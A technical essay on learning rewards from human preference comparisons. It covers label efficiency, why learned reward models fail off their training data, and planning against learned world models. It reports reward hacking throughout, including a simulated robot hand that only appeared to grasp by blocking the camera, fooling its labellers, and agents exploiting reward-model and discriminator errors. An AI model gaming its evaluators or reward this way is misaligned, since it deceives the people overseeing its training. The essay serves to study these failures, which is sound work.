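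An agent can also learn to exploit what the labeller doesn't see. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Continuous human feedback didn't prevent this because the labellers were fooled. The researchers drew thick white lines in the scene to help people judge depth, which solved that particular problem.

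In simulation, the agents could make many mistakes with little consequence. At 15 steps a second, the 50 million steps of an Atari run amount to about 39 days of play, and a real robot would have spent most of the 70 hours before it learned to backflip falling over. *SENIOR* (2025) tests a more efficient method on six simulated and four real manipulation tasks, but still describes the amount of feedback and experience needed as an obstacle to using preference-based learning.

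People may not need to keep giving feedback throughout training. In *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), 50 people gave feedback while agents learned in real time. The agents then trained on the learned rewards with no human input, for 15 minutes in a bowling game and 50 minutes in two other tasks. Reward models that pooled all the evaluators' feedback did best, and in the more complex tasks they beat expert-designed rewards. These agents continued from their human-guided training, whereas the agents that failed on a frozen reward in Atari had started again from scratch and trained for the equivalent of weeks of play.

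## How much feedback and exploration an agent without a prior needs

An agent trained from scratch on preferences can't improve without a useful reward model, and the reward model can't become useful without informative comparisons, which an agent acting at random rarely provides. A four-legged robot with random weights mostly twitches and falls over. A labeller choosing between two clips of this is close to guessing, and a reward model fitted to those labels gives the agent little guidance. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, attribute the slow start of earlier methods to this problem. A random policy visits few states and does nothing coherent, so people need to give many labels before the agent shows any progress.

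### What a comparison can convey

The answer to a two-way question carries at most one bit, so the 700 comparisons used to train the simulated robots in 2017 carried at most 700 bits about what people wanted. Developers now pretrain large language models on up to tens of trillions of tokens of text. Even if a model learned only a thousandth of a bit from each token, it would learn ten billion bits from ten trillion tokens.

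These figures measure different things, though. Much of what a language model learns from text is grammar and facts, while a simulated robot learns how to move from the simulator, which can supply almost unlimited experience. The 700 bits only have to specify the goal. In principle, they can single out one goal from more than 10²¹⁰ possibilities, and specifying "move to the right" takes far fewer bits. The limit matters more for preferences that the comparisons don't cover. If two groups of people would give the same answers about all 700 pairs but disagree about everything else, the method can't train a different agent for each group.

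Most comparisons carry much less than one bit. Suppose the reward model gives each of two clips an even chance of being better. If their true rewards differ by 3 points, a labeller who follows the Bradley-Terry model picks the better clip 95% of the time, and the answer carries 0.72 bits. If they differ by 0.2 points, the labeller is right only 55% of the time and the answer carries 0.007 bits, so 700 such comparisons supply about 5 bits in total. An easy comparison can also be useless if the reward model already predicts the answer, so the most informative pairs are those that the labeller can judge reliably but the reward model can't predict.

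### Exploring before anyone gives feedback

PEBBLE starts by letting the agent explore without any feedback. The agent is rewarded for reaching new states, and the reward is larger the further its current state is from the nearest ones in its memory. A robot that keeps falling over in the same way soon gets very little reward. After 10,000 steps the agent's movements are more varied and coherent, and people start comparing clips of them.

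PEBBLE also makes better use of old experience. The algorithms used in 2017 learned only from recent behaviour, partly because stored rewards went out of date as the reward model changed. PEBBLE uses SAC, which learns from stored experience, and recalculates the reward of every stored step whenever the reward model changes. If the agent has stored 100,000 steps, 20 new labels can improve the rewards for all of them.

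With 1,400 labels from a scripted teacher, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward on a simulated cheetah, two-legged walker and quadruped. Lee and colleagues also rebuilt the 2017 method with PPO, but it didn't match PPO trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 labels. PEBBLE also matched SAC trained on the true reward on six robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. On the quadruped, recalculating old rewards improved results significantly, and the exploration period improved them further. Exploration also helped the PPO version on two of the three bodies. Since PPO can't reuse the stored exploration data, the benefit must have come from a better starting policy, more informative clips or both.

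In a separate test, Lee and colleagues gave the feedback themselves. They taught the one-legged Hopper to backflip with 50 comparisons, a task that took 900 in 2017, and the quadruped to wave a front leg with 200. A walker trained on the benchmark's own reward got the maximum score while using only one leg, but with 200 human comparisons it learned to walk on both. The drop from 900 to 50 isn't a controlled result, because the people who designed the method also chose the labels and judged the videos.

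Rewarding novelty works only if the distance between two states reflects a meaningful difference between them. It usually does when each state is a list of joint positions and speeds, but with camera images, a moving shadow could count as novel. Rewarding novelty would also give a real robot an incentive to knock things over, since that produces new states.

### Choosing which clips to compare

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a set of tests for preference-based agents, compared several ways of choosing pairs to label. On the quadruped, choosing pairs about which the reward models were uncertain worked better than choosing at random, even though the simulated labeller judged more of the uncertain pairs to be ties. Choosing pairs that covered the agent's experience as widely as possible didn't help. In the PEBBLE experiments, choosing uncertain pairs brought no extra gain on the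 simpler walker and cheetah.

Choosing clips by the reward model's uncertainty can also select useless ones. *SENIOR* gives the example of a robot arm that hardly moves. The clip's predicted reward may be very uncertain, but a label for it provides little information about the task. The method therefore selects clips in which the gripper covers some distance, then pairs clips that show movement in different directions. It also gives the agent a bonus for visiting positions that are common in the preference data but rare in its own experience, and reduces this bonus as training continues.

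On six Meta-World tasks, with 250 to 1,000 labels each, the best version succeeded 97% of the time on average, compared with 53% for PEBBLE. The best version was built on another algorithm, which reached 54% without the additions. Adding them to PEBBLE raised its success rate to 86%. On a door-locking task, the best version reached nearly 100% with 250 labels, while the other methods needed 1,000 or more.

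Such pairs were chosen partly because people should find them easier to judge, but the experiment used a scripted teacher that compared hidden rewards, so difficulty played no part. The improvement must have come from more informative pairs and better exploration, and the experiment doesn't show whether people would make fewer mistakes. The researchers also trained the policies in simulation before transferring them to a real arm, so the tests on the arm didn't involve learning in the real world. The preference for movement relies on human knowledge of these particular tasks, and would be a poor guide for teaching a robot to hold a tray still.

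### Training several policies at once

Once an agent scores well under its current reward model, its clips start to look alike, and new comparisons add little. In *PB²*, Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025) try to prevent this by training three policies with a shared reward model. One policy maximises the learned reward. The other two get a bonus when a separate network can identify from a state which policy produced it, but only while their learned reward is at least 90% of the first policy's. After each round of labels, these two restart as copies of the first policy and then diverge.

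In a simulated maze, the first four labels led the reward model to favour the wrong area. An earlier single-policy method, QPA, was still stuck there after 20 labels. With three policies, one had found a better route by 12 labels, and all three were following it by 16. Average scores after 20 labels were 146 for the three policies and 111 for QPA. With eight labels, however, the three policies had the lowest average of the five methods tested. These figures come from five runs that varied widely.

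In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models and used the disagreement between them to decide what to ask people. Driss and colleagues gave each of their agents its own reward model from a similar ensemble, in place of the bonus. The reward models were very similar, and the agents performed about as well as QPA, which doesn't try to represent uncertainty. Agreement within an ensemble may therefore be weak evidence that the reward models have learned what people want.

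### Labellers who make mistakes

B-Pref replaces the usual perfect teacher with simulated labellers, each of which has one human-like limitation.

| Simulated labeller | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with more true reward |
| Stochastic | Picks at random, with Bradley-Terry probabilities |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skip | Rejects the pair if both clips have little reward |
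| Equal | Calls a tie if the rewards are close |
| Myopic | Gives less weight to earlier steps (12% for a step 20 steps before the end) |

On the quadruped, agents learned better from the Skip and Equal labellers than from the Oracle. Letting people reject two bad clips may therefore help with the circular problem, at least on a hard task. Both PEBBLE and the PPO version of the 2017 method often did badly with the Stochastic and Mistake labellers. Lee and colleagues tried label smoothing, a standard way to make a network less confident in its training labels, but it didn't help. In *SENIOR*, making 10% of labels wrong also sharply reduced performance on two tasks.

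Ibarz and colleagues had found that errors at a similar rate did much harm in only one of their nine Atari games. One possible reason is that they used far more labels. If errors are random, an error rate of 10% reduces the most information an answer can carry from 1 bit to 0.53 bits. At that rate, 700 labels carry at most 372 bits, while the 6,800 labels in an Atari run carry up to about 3,600. The tasks and algorithms also differed, so this explanation is only a guess.

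People probably make most of their mistakes on clips that look alike. Driss and colleagues simulated this by giving a random label whenever two clips' true returns were within 10% of each other. With 100 labels, their three policies scored about 750 on the walker, compared with 400 for QPA and 350 for PEBBLE. With perfect labels, the three policies and QPA did about equally well. The advantage on this task therefore seems to come mainly from giving the labeller clips that are easier to tell apart, although no person took part in the experiment.

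### Random exploration with a guarantee

The evidence that these methods need few labels is experimental. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) prove how many labels are enough for a simpler class of rewards. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features, such as a cart's speed and a pole's angle, with unknown weights.

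Their algorithm keeps a range of plausible weights. In each round it draws a random set from around that range, trains a policy to maximise the resulting reward, and asks a labeller to compare that policy's behaviour with the previous policy's. Where the comparisons have revealed little about a feature, its weight varies more from round to round, so the agent tries behaviour that will reveal more. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of comparisons needed to get within ε of the best possible policy is at most of the order of

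κ × d³ / ε²

Halving the permitted error multiplies this bound by four, and doubling the number of features multiplies it by eight. The factor κ grows with the largest possible difference in reward between two trajectories, from about 22 for a difference of 3 points to about 22,000 for a difference of 10. When one trajectory is far better than the other, nearly everyone picks it, so their answers don't show how much better it is.

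A more practical version collects many pairs before asking anyone about them. It then uses experimental design, the branch of statistics about choosing measurements, to pick the pairs that would most narrow the range of plausible weights. Labellers can answer a whole batch at once. On a simulated pole-balancing task with synthetic labels, this version scored highest and needed far fewer labels than the basic one. In the worst case, though, careful selection can't help much. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues cite an earlier proof that the number of queries must grow in proportion to the number of rounds for the total loss of reward to grow only with the square root of the number of rounds.

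The guarantee also assumes a reinforcement learning algorithm that can find a nearly optimal policy for any reward it receives. Finding such a policy may be the hardest part for an agent that starts with a random policy and faces a long task.

### Bringing human knowledge back

*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes few-shot preference learning, in which researchers pretrain a reward model on similar tasks and then adapt it to the new one, instead of starting from random weights. If the earlier tasks have narrowed the possible goals to a thousand equally likely ones, ten perfectly chosen comparisons with reliable answers are enough to identify the right one. The new labeller has less to do because people already labelled the earlier tasks or wrote rewards for them. The agent also depends on their choice of tasks. If no earlier task penalised spilling water, there is no particular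 reason to expect the pretrained reward model to penalise it.

Developers can also replace the labeller with a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text. In *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) used Google's Gemini to label pairs of clips of a simulated robot arm. For each clip, they gave Gemini the first, middle and last frames and a short task description, such as "to open the drawer". They prompted it to describe and compare the clips, then choose one. Gemini labelled 10,000 pairs in about ten hours. It was right about 70% of the time on three tasks and 81% on the fourth.

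Trained on these labels with the contrastive method of Hejna and colleagues, the robot succeeded 70% of the time on average, compared with 78% when trained on perfect labels and 52% when trained to imitate the recordings. If Gemini's errors were random, 10,000 labels at 70% accuracy would carry up to about 1,200 bits, more than 700 perfect labels would. But a model's errors are probably not random. If three frames don't show whether the arm hit a glass on its way to the drawer, asking about thousands more clips won't help.

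The experiment also avoids the circular problem, because the robot learned from 2,500 recorded episodes, about half of them successful. It therefore doesn't test whether Gemini could guide an agent whose clips all show failure. Luu and colleagues compared their results with those of RL-VLM-F, which was designed for agents that learn by trial and error, but they trained it on the same fixed recordings.

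With such a labeller, the policy can still start from random weights and have no human reference, but its reward depends on a model trained on an enormous amount of human material. This brings back the imitation prior in one of the two places where it enters RLHF. The agent gets the labeller's broad understanding of instructions, along with its mistakes. It doesn't get a human habit of moving carefully unless the labeller detects and rewards careful movement.

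### Long and open-ended tasks

The number of labels might become unmanageable for tasks that last hours or have no fixed end. Watching 700 pairs of 1.5-second clips takes 35 minutes. If each clip lasted an hour, it would take 1,400 hours, and the answers would still carry at most 700 bits. The bound of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues also gets much worse when people compare whole trajectories. If a task becomes ten times as long and the largest difference in reward rises from 3 points to 30, κ rises from 22 to about 10 trillion. The bound is for the worst case, so real tasks may need far fewer labels, but the guarantee is no longer useful.

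However, a longer task doesn't necessarily have a more complicated goal. "Reach the flag" is the same instruction whether the flag is ten metres or ten kilometres away. People can also compare short stretches of a long task and give credit for progress, as they did in Enduro. The number of labels then needn't grow in proportion to the task's length, although the agent may need much more experience to find the flag. Vision-language models could supply more labels cheaply, but training would then depend on human data again.

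The experiments so far don't settle the question. B-Pref uses tasks with frequent rewards and direct readings of the robot's body, and leaves camera images and rare rewards to later work. Luu and colleagues also leave long tasks with several stages to future work. None of the experiments in this section measured how many more labels an agent needs when the task gets longer but the goal stays the same.

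The amount of feedback an agent needs may depend more on how many separate things people care about than on the length of the task. A robot crossing an empty field for an hour might need only a few dozen comparisons to learn where to go. A robot that spends a minute in a kitchen has to learn about hot pans, wet floors, other people's food and pets, and without a prior it needs feedback on each.

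## Why learned reward models fail when the agent leaves the training data

A reward model scores every situation, but comparisons determine those scores only where there is data. Elsewhere, the scores depend on how the network extrapolates, so they may be too high in some places and too low in others. These errors might roughly cancel out if the agent reached unfamiliar situations at random, but reinforcement learning trains the agent to seek high scores, which pushes it towards situations that the reward model overrates.

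### A room that the labels barely cover

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) built a small task in which this happens. A wall with a narrow gap divides a 20-by-20 grid into an inside room and an outside room. The true reward ranges from −1 to +10 per step and favours staying inside. The agent learned from 2,500 synthetic comparisons of 30-step stretches of behaviour. It typically stayed inside, so the comparisons often covered the outside room poorly.

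Suppose the learned reward is exactly right inside, at 10 points per step. Suppose also that the network's scores for the outside room's 200 or so cells follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5. Each of these cells has only a 2.3% chance of scoring above 10, but there is a 99% chance that at least one of them does.

Suppose one outside cell scores 13. McKinney and colleagues multiplied each later step's reward by a further 0.99, so an agent that stays inside forever collects 10/(1 − 0.99) = 1,000 points. An agent that walks for 20 steps through cells worth nothing, then stays in the overrated cell, collects 0.99²⁰ × 1,300 = 1,063 points, so the best policy under the learned reward is to leave the room.

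The original agent may never find such a cell, because it has already learned to stay inside. To expose these errors, McKinney and colleagues froze the reward model and solved for new policies from scratch. Some of the new policies did much better than the original agents, but almost as many did much worse, with true returns near zero.

They then replaced the single reward network with an ensemble of five and averaged the scores. Every new policy did at least as well as the original agent. The original agents performed about the same with one network as with five, so a test of those agents alone would not have shown the benefit.

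In the numerical example, averaging five networks with independent errors cuts the standard deviation of the error from 5 to 2.2. The chance that some outside cell scores above 10 falls from 99% to less than 0.1%. But if the networks' errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, the chance is still 95%.

### Better agents, worse reward models

McKinney and colleagues ran a similar test on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose true reward depends on its forward speed and the size of its actions. Each reward model learned from 2,000 synthetic comparisons, collected over 50 rounds. They varied how much the original agent trained between rounds, from 1 million steps in total to 8 million. For each setting, they trained ten reward models, then froze each one and used it to train five new agents from random weights.

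More training improved the original agents but made the new agents worse. In an 8-million-step run, the agent trains for 160,000 steps between batches of 40 comparisons. In the example that McKinney and colleagues examined, most clips from such a run showed high-reward behaviour, while clips from a 1-million-step run covered a much wider range. They suspect that the reward model overfits to good running and gives poor guidance to an agent that is still flailing. The Pong agents trained only on early labels had the opposite problem, because their reward models were trained on little except bad play. A new agent has to get from flailing to running, so its reward model needs data on every stage in between.

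McKinney and colleagues argue that if a learned reward can't train a new agent, the method has really learned a policy and used the reward as a training aid. That may be enough for a developer who needs one policy for one environment, but not for anyone who wants to reuse the reward with a stronger algorithm or a different kind of agent.

The experiments used simple environments and simple true rewards. In HalfCheetah, the reward is essentially a linear function of the network's inputs. In a 10-by-10 grid where the agent only had to reach a corner, training the original agent for longer didn't harm the new agents. The experiments also don't establish whether the failures of frozen reward models in Atari have the same cause, or whether ensembles and shorter training would help in larger systems.

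Training a new agent on a frozen reward model doesn't always fail. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) reports that new agents trained on frozen PEBBLE rewards usually did slightly worse than the original agents on a simulated walker. On a quadruped, they did worse, equally well or better, depending on the amount of feedback.

### Rewards that depend on the wrong feature

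A reward model can also go wrong in familiar situations, by relying on something that merely accompanies success. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, trained reward networks directly on the true reward, using an expert's behaviour, which should be easier than learning from preferences. In one task, an agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal block, which it covers on arrival. The network learned to give 1 point whenever the picture contained no goal block and 0 otherwise. When the researchers removed the block from the picture, the network gave the agent nearly full reward for doing nothing.

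In the Atari game Seaquest, the learned reward network relied mainly on the score display. In Breakout, it relied on the ball because the score display updates one step too late to be useful. Christiano and colleagues had prevented this shortcut in 2017 by blanking out the score.

A reward model that uses the wrong feature can still train a good policy. The goal-block network did so in a world with two goals, even though its scores were badly off. Covering one of the two blocks still raised the score, and a policy depends on which outcomes score higher than others. Michaud and colleagues point out that the same network would fail if the world contained an object that deleted the goal blocks, because the agent would head for it.

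*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) reports more harmful cases in three simulated robot tasks. A program labelled 52,326 pairs of trajectories from an expert policy with varying amounts of random action mixed in, so the data ranged from expert to random behaviour. The reward models predicted held-out comparisons well, but most of the policies trained on them failed.

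| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Each failing policy scored higher under its own learned reward than the policy trained on the true reward did, so reinforcement learning did not cause the failures. The reaching robot folded its arm and spun as fast as it could. Speed was slightly correlated with reward in the training data, and the spinning robot reached speeds far beyond any in that data.

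The feeding robot moved the spoon towards the person's mouth, then past it and behind the head. In nearly all the training trajectories, the spoon approached from the front, where a smaller front-to-back coordinate always meant it was closer to the mouth. The reward model learned to favour a smaller coordinate, so the reward kept rising after the spoon had passed the mouth. More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't reveal the mistake, because favouring a smaller coordinate and favouring a spoon closer to the mouth would rank trajectories differently only when the spoon goes behind the head.

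Tien and colleagues also hid the food from the feeding robot's reward model. Success fell from 97% to 4%, and the robot spilled the food while bringing the spoon to the mouth. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food. The reward model needs such information to learn what people are judging, even if a policy with the right reward can manage without it.

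HalfCheetah was an exception. With 7,140 or more comparisons, its reward model no longer scored a bad policy above a good one. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the true reward depending almost entirely on speed, which the network received as an input. McKinney and colleagues' reward models that failed on the same robot were trained on fewer comparisons, and in the long training runs those comparisons mostly showed the robot running well.

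### Why low error on the training data isn't enough

The reward model's average error under a new policy depends on its error on the training data and on how far the new policy's behaviour is from that data. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) proves a bound with these two ingredients. A simple version follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

average error under the new policy ≤ √(1 + χ²) × root-mean-square error on the training data

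where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the new policy's behaviour from the training data. Suppose the root-mean-square error is 0.1 points. For the top-1% quantilizer, χ² is 99, so the average error is at most 1 point. For a policy that always does something found once in a million times in the data, 1 + χ² is a million, and the limit is 100 points. The error can really be that large. If the reward model is wrong by 100 points about that one behaviour and right about everything else, its mean squared error is 10⁻⁶ × 100² = 0.01, which is 0.1 squared. If the behaviour never occurs in the data, the bound gives no limit at all.

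A KL penalty towards the policy that produced the data doesn't close this gap. Suppose ordinary behaviour is worth 0 and scores 0, while a one-in-a-million behaviour is worth −1 but scores 2. The root-mean-square error on the original policy's behaviour is only 0.003. With a penalty weight of β = 0.1, the score multiplies the odds of the bad behaviour by e²⁰, or about 485 million, so the optimal policy produces it 99.8% of the time. A set of 100,000 comparisons drawn from the original policy has an 18% chance of containing at least one example of it.

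With β = 1, the optimal policy would show this behaviour only about seven times in a million. But whatever β is, a behaviour with a small probability p becomes roughly as likely as everything else combined once its score reaches β ln(1/p). If it is really worth −1, it adds about

p × (1 + β ln(1/p))²

to the mean squared error, and this shrinks towards zero as p does. At β = 1 and a probability of one in a billion, a score of 20.7 is enough, and the mean squared error is smaller than in the first example. So for any fixed β, and any training error above zero, some reward model meets that error and still has a bad regularized optimum, provided that behaviour can be rare enough and scores have no upper limit. The argument doesn't need heavy-tailed errors, only one rare behaviour that the model badly overrates. It shows that such reward models exist, not that training usually produces them.

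### More labels, ensembles and pessimism

The most direct remedy is to keep collecting labels as the agent's behaviour changes. If the feeding robot moves the spoon behind someone's head, a labeller can prefer another clip, which gives the reward model data it was missing. But people have to stay available to label clips, and the reward model may still fail to train a new agent, as in the 2018 Atari test.

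New labels don't always fix the original agent. In a test they describe as preliminary, Tien and colleagues started with a trained reward model and ran 50 rounds of updates. In each round, they sampled ten trajectories from the latest policy, labelled preferences by comparing these with each other and with the old data, and retrained both the reward model and the policy. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons stayed high, but the policy still performed badly.

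Ensembles need no extra labels, but they multiply the computation needed to train and run the reward model, and they help only with errors that differ between the networks. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, describe a shared error in the tomato-watering grid. An ensemble of five reward models learned from 1,800 comparisons, in many of which the better trajectory visited more tomatoes. The ensemble therefore rewarded the agent for being in a tomato's cell, so the agent stayed in one. The true reward counted only the first visit to each tomato.

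Pessimism, the idea behind the chi-squared penalty, goes further than averaging. One simple rule uses the lowest score in the ensemble. Suppose five networks score an outside cell in the two-room task at 22, 4, 17, −2 and 14, and an inside cell at between 9.8 and 10.2. The outside cell's average is 11, which is enough to attract the agent, but its lowest score is −2. The same rule would keep the agent away from an outside cell that was worth 20 if the networks disagreed about it. This is a serious drawback for an agent trained from scratch, which has to try unfamiliar behaviour to learn anything. A pessimistic reward would often penalise the new states that PEBBLE's exploration period encourages.

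An agent can learn to exploit a penalty for leaving the training data. Tien and colleagues used a discriminator to penalise KL divergence from the reward model's data. The agent found behaviour that fooled the discriminator as well as the reward model, and it performed worse than with no penalty. Tien and colleagues had kept the discriminator fixed while the agent trained. Laidlaw and colleagues also used a discriminator for this penalty but kept retraining it, and they got much better results.

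### Repairing a hand-written reward

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use comparisons to correct a reward that a person has written. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), adds a learned correction to the written reward at each step. In every round, it trains a policy on the corrected reward, collects comparisons between that policy's trajectories and those of a reference policy, and refits the correction.

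Suppose the written reward gives 50 points to a robot that stands in the sprinkler and 30 to a reference robot that waters three tomatoes, but the labeller prefers the reference robot. The correction could raise the reference robot's total or lower the sprinkler robot's. PBRR favours lowering the sprinkler robot's total, on the assumption that people who write rewards overrate bad behaviour more often than they underrate good behaviour. It also discourages changes to trajectories that the written reward already ranked correctly. Without these two rules, the correction in the tomato grid raised the reward for the reference robot's route, and the new policy copied that route without exploring the rest of the grid.

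The researchers tested PBRR on the same four kinds of task as Laidlaw and colleagues, using synthetic labels. In the tomato, pandemic and insulin tasks, PBRR significantly outperformed every alternative at some point in training. In the traffic task, it did about as well as the best alternative. Learning a reward from scratch, one of the alternatives, was often unstable, with performance rising and falling as more labels arrived.

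Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also froze the repaired rewards and trained new policies on them with different random seeds. In the traffic, pandemic and insulin simulations, the new policies were still close to optimal. Training them for longer than the original policies had been trained did no harm in the traffic simulation and improved results in the pandemic simulation, but eventually made performance worse in the insulin simulation. The researchers advise training a new policy for about as long as the policies used during the repair.

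This may be an easier test than the one McKinney and colleagues used. In these three simulations, policies normally started from the reference policy's weights during the repair. If the retrained policies also started there, they didn't need to go through the flailing stage that caused trouble in HalfCheetah.

PBRR needs an informative written reward but not a competent reference policy, since a randomly initialised one worked about as well. In the tomato grid, PBRR didn't reach near-optimal performance when a random network replaced the written reward. The method can also stop too early. Once the new policy beats the reference policy, the labels agree with the reward, so the reward isn't corrected further, even if the written reward undervalues a third option that is better than both.

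Each round also required a lot of labelling, with 361 comparisons in the tomato and traffic tasks and 6,241 in the pandemic task. Most of the comparisons covered whole episodes, which people might find hard to judge.

### Why language models stay closer to their reward model's data

In the standard RLHF recipe, people compare answers from the reference model, so the KL penalty also measures how far the policy has moved from the reward model's training data. If a developer reuses a reward model with a different language model, the penalty measures the distance from a model that did not produce that data, so it protects less against the reward model's errors outside the data.

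The policy that training starts from also matters. In the 20-step task, the pretrained model succeeds about once in 87 tries, so 1,000 comparisons, each between two of its attempts, would include about 23 successes. These would give the reward model examples of the behaviour that training is meant to make common. The random agent's first 1,000 comparisons would almost certainly include no successes. A policy that always succeeds is also much further from the random agent (27.7 nats) than from the pretrained model (4.5 nats).

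Language models still drift away from the data. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that training changes which reward model errors matter, because the final policy gives more weight to high-scoring answers. In the dripping-tap example, the washer answer made up 1% of the reference model's answers and 59% of the optimal policy's at β = 0.5, so an error in its score counts 59 times as much after training as it did in the data.

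*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) addresses this drift without new labels. It refits the reward model as training proceeds, giving more weight to old comparisons whose answers the policy has become more likely to produce. An answer that is now three times as likely counts about three times as much. This significantly improved summarisation and chatbot training results. The method works only if the old data contain some examples of what the policy now does, which is plausible for a language model whose KL divergence from its reference is a few nats. If the old data are clips of a random agent, reweighting them cannot supply examples of a skill that none of the clips show.

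## Planning against a learned reward inside a learned world model

A trained policy can exploit only the reward-model errors that training happened to find. A planning agent instead searches for high-scoring behaviour each time it acts. If it also uses a learned world model to predict the results of its actions, the search can exploit errors in both the reward model and the world model.

### One planning cycle

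Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, built a small planner of this kind. (One of the colleagues is Yann LeCun, whose company AMI Labs plans to build agents along these lines.) In one of its tasks, Push-T, the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. A planning cycle has six steps:

1. A network compresses the current camera image into 192 numbers, called the latent state. It does the same to a picture of the goal.
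2. The planner draws 300 random action sequences from a bell curve.
3. For each sequence, a second network predicts the next latent state from the current one and the first action, then feeds its own prediction back in, for five steps. Each step covers five actions.
4. The planner computes a cost for each sequence, which is the squared distance between the last predicted state and the goal's latent state.
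5. It keeps the 30 cheapest sequences, fits a new bell curve to them, and draws again, for 30 rounds in all.
6. The agent carries out the resulting 25 actions, takes a new picture and starts again.

The search in steps 2 to 5 is the cross-entropy method. On Push-T it evaluates 9,000 plans per cycle. An agent with a learned reward works the same way, except that in step 4 a reward model scores the predicted states and the planner adds up the scores.

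The two networks learn together from recorded images and actions, without rewards. If they only had to minimise prediction error, the encoder could give every image the same latent state. Every prediction would then be correct and every plan would have a cost of zero. Maes and colleagues prevent this with a second loss term that pushes the latent states towards a bell-curve distribution.

The Dreamer agents instead practise inside their world model during training, which produces a policy that can act without it. Such an agent acts quickly but generally needs more training if its reward changes, whereas a planner can pursue a new goal the next time it plans. Developers can test a finished policy or a planner knowing that its weights won't change, but a planner starts a new search in each new situation, and that search may turn up an error that no test revealed.

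### Mispredicted and misjudged plans

Let s be the real outcome of a plan and ŝ the predicted one, with r for true worth and r̂ for the reward model's score. The planner sees only r̂(ŝ). Its error splits into two parts:

r̂(ŝ) − r(s) = [ r̂(ŝ) − r(ŝ) ] + [ r(ŝ) − r(s) ]

The first bracket is the reward model's misjudgement of the predicted outcome. The second is the difference in worth between what the world model predicted and what would really happen. Suppose a robot has to bring someone a glass of water:

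| Plan | Score, r̂(ŝ) | Worth of predicted outcome, r(ŝ) | Worth of real outcome, r(s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry it slowly | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Carry it fast | 9 | 9 | −5 |
| Hold it up to the camera | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Slide it along the table | 12 | 3 | −5 |

The world model wrongly predicts that the glass will survive being carried fast, and the reward model scores a glass too highly when it fills the picture. Sliding the glass combines both errors, which total 17 points, and the planner chooses it.

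Even unbiased errors cause the planner to overrate the plan it chooses, because it favours plans whose errors raise their scores. If many plans are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors, the highest-scoring of 10 plans is overrated by about 1.5 standard deviations on average, rising to 2.5 for 100 plans and 3.2 for 1,000. If the reward model and the world model each add an independent error with a standard deviation of one point, the combined standard deviation is √2 points, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans is overrated by about 4.6 points on average.

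Search can still be worthwhile. If the plans' true quality also varies, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the top-rated plan out of 1,000 scores about 7.9 points above average. About 5.3 of those points reflect true quality and 2.6 are error. The share due to error is larger if errors have heavy tails, or if they are largest among mediocre plans.

Looking further ahead makes prediction harder, because each prediction builds on the previous one, including its errors. It also increases the number of plans to search. With ten choices at each step, there are 100,000 five-step plans and 10 billion ten-step plans.

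Frequent replanning helps with misprediction by the world model. If the glass starts to wobble, the next picture shows it, and the planner can slow down, provided the glass hasn't already fallen. Replanning doesn't help with misjudgement by the reward model. If the robot is holding the glass up to the camera and the reward model scores that too highly, it will score the next picture too highly as well, and the robot will plan to keep the glass there.

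### A planner with the same form as the RLHF optimum

Another common planner, model predictive path integral control (MPPI), replaces the cut-off at the 30 best plans with smooth weights. It approximates the solution to a problem very like the one in RLHF: find the distribution q over plans that minimises

average cost under q + λ × KL(q ‖ p)

where p is a prior distribution over plans and λ is a temperature. The derivation is the same as for RLHF, with negative cost as the reward and λ in place of β, and the optimum is

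q*(plan) = p(plan) × exp(−cost/λ) / Z

MPPI samples plans from p, weights each by exp(−cost/λ), and averages their actions using those weights. At λ = 1, three sampled plans with costs of 1, 2 and 4 get 70.5%, 26% and 3.5% of the weight. The weights omit the prior p because it already determines which plans are sampled. If one plan passes a chair on the left and another passes it on the right, their average may run into the chair.

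One round of the cross-entropy method resembles a quantilizer, because keeping the 30 highest-scoring of 300 plans amounts to sampling from the top 10%. But each round starts from the result of the previous one, so the quantilizer's cap on harm doesn't hold over 30 rounds.

MPPI's prior is usually random noise around the previous plan. The KL term then keeps the new plan close to the last one, much as PPO keeps a policy close to its previous version. This KL term contains no information about what people do.

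A model of human action would change which plans the search favours. Suppose a robot arm can reach straight across a table, past someone's hand, at a cost of 1, or go around at a cost of 3. If the prior gives the two plans equal probability, then at temperature λ = 1 the optimum goes straight across 88% of the time. If people reach past a hand like that only one time in a thousand, a prior that matches their behaviour lowers this to 0.7%. A sample of 300 plans from that prior would have only a 26% chance of including the straight path. The protection weakens quickly as the temperature falls, and at λ = 0.2 the optimum under the human prior goes straight across 96% of the time.

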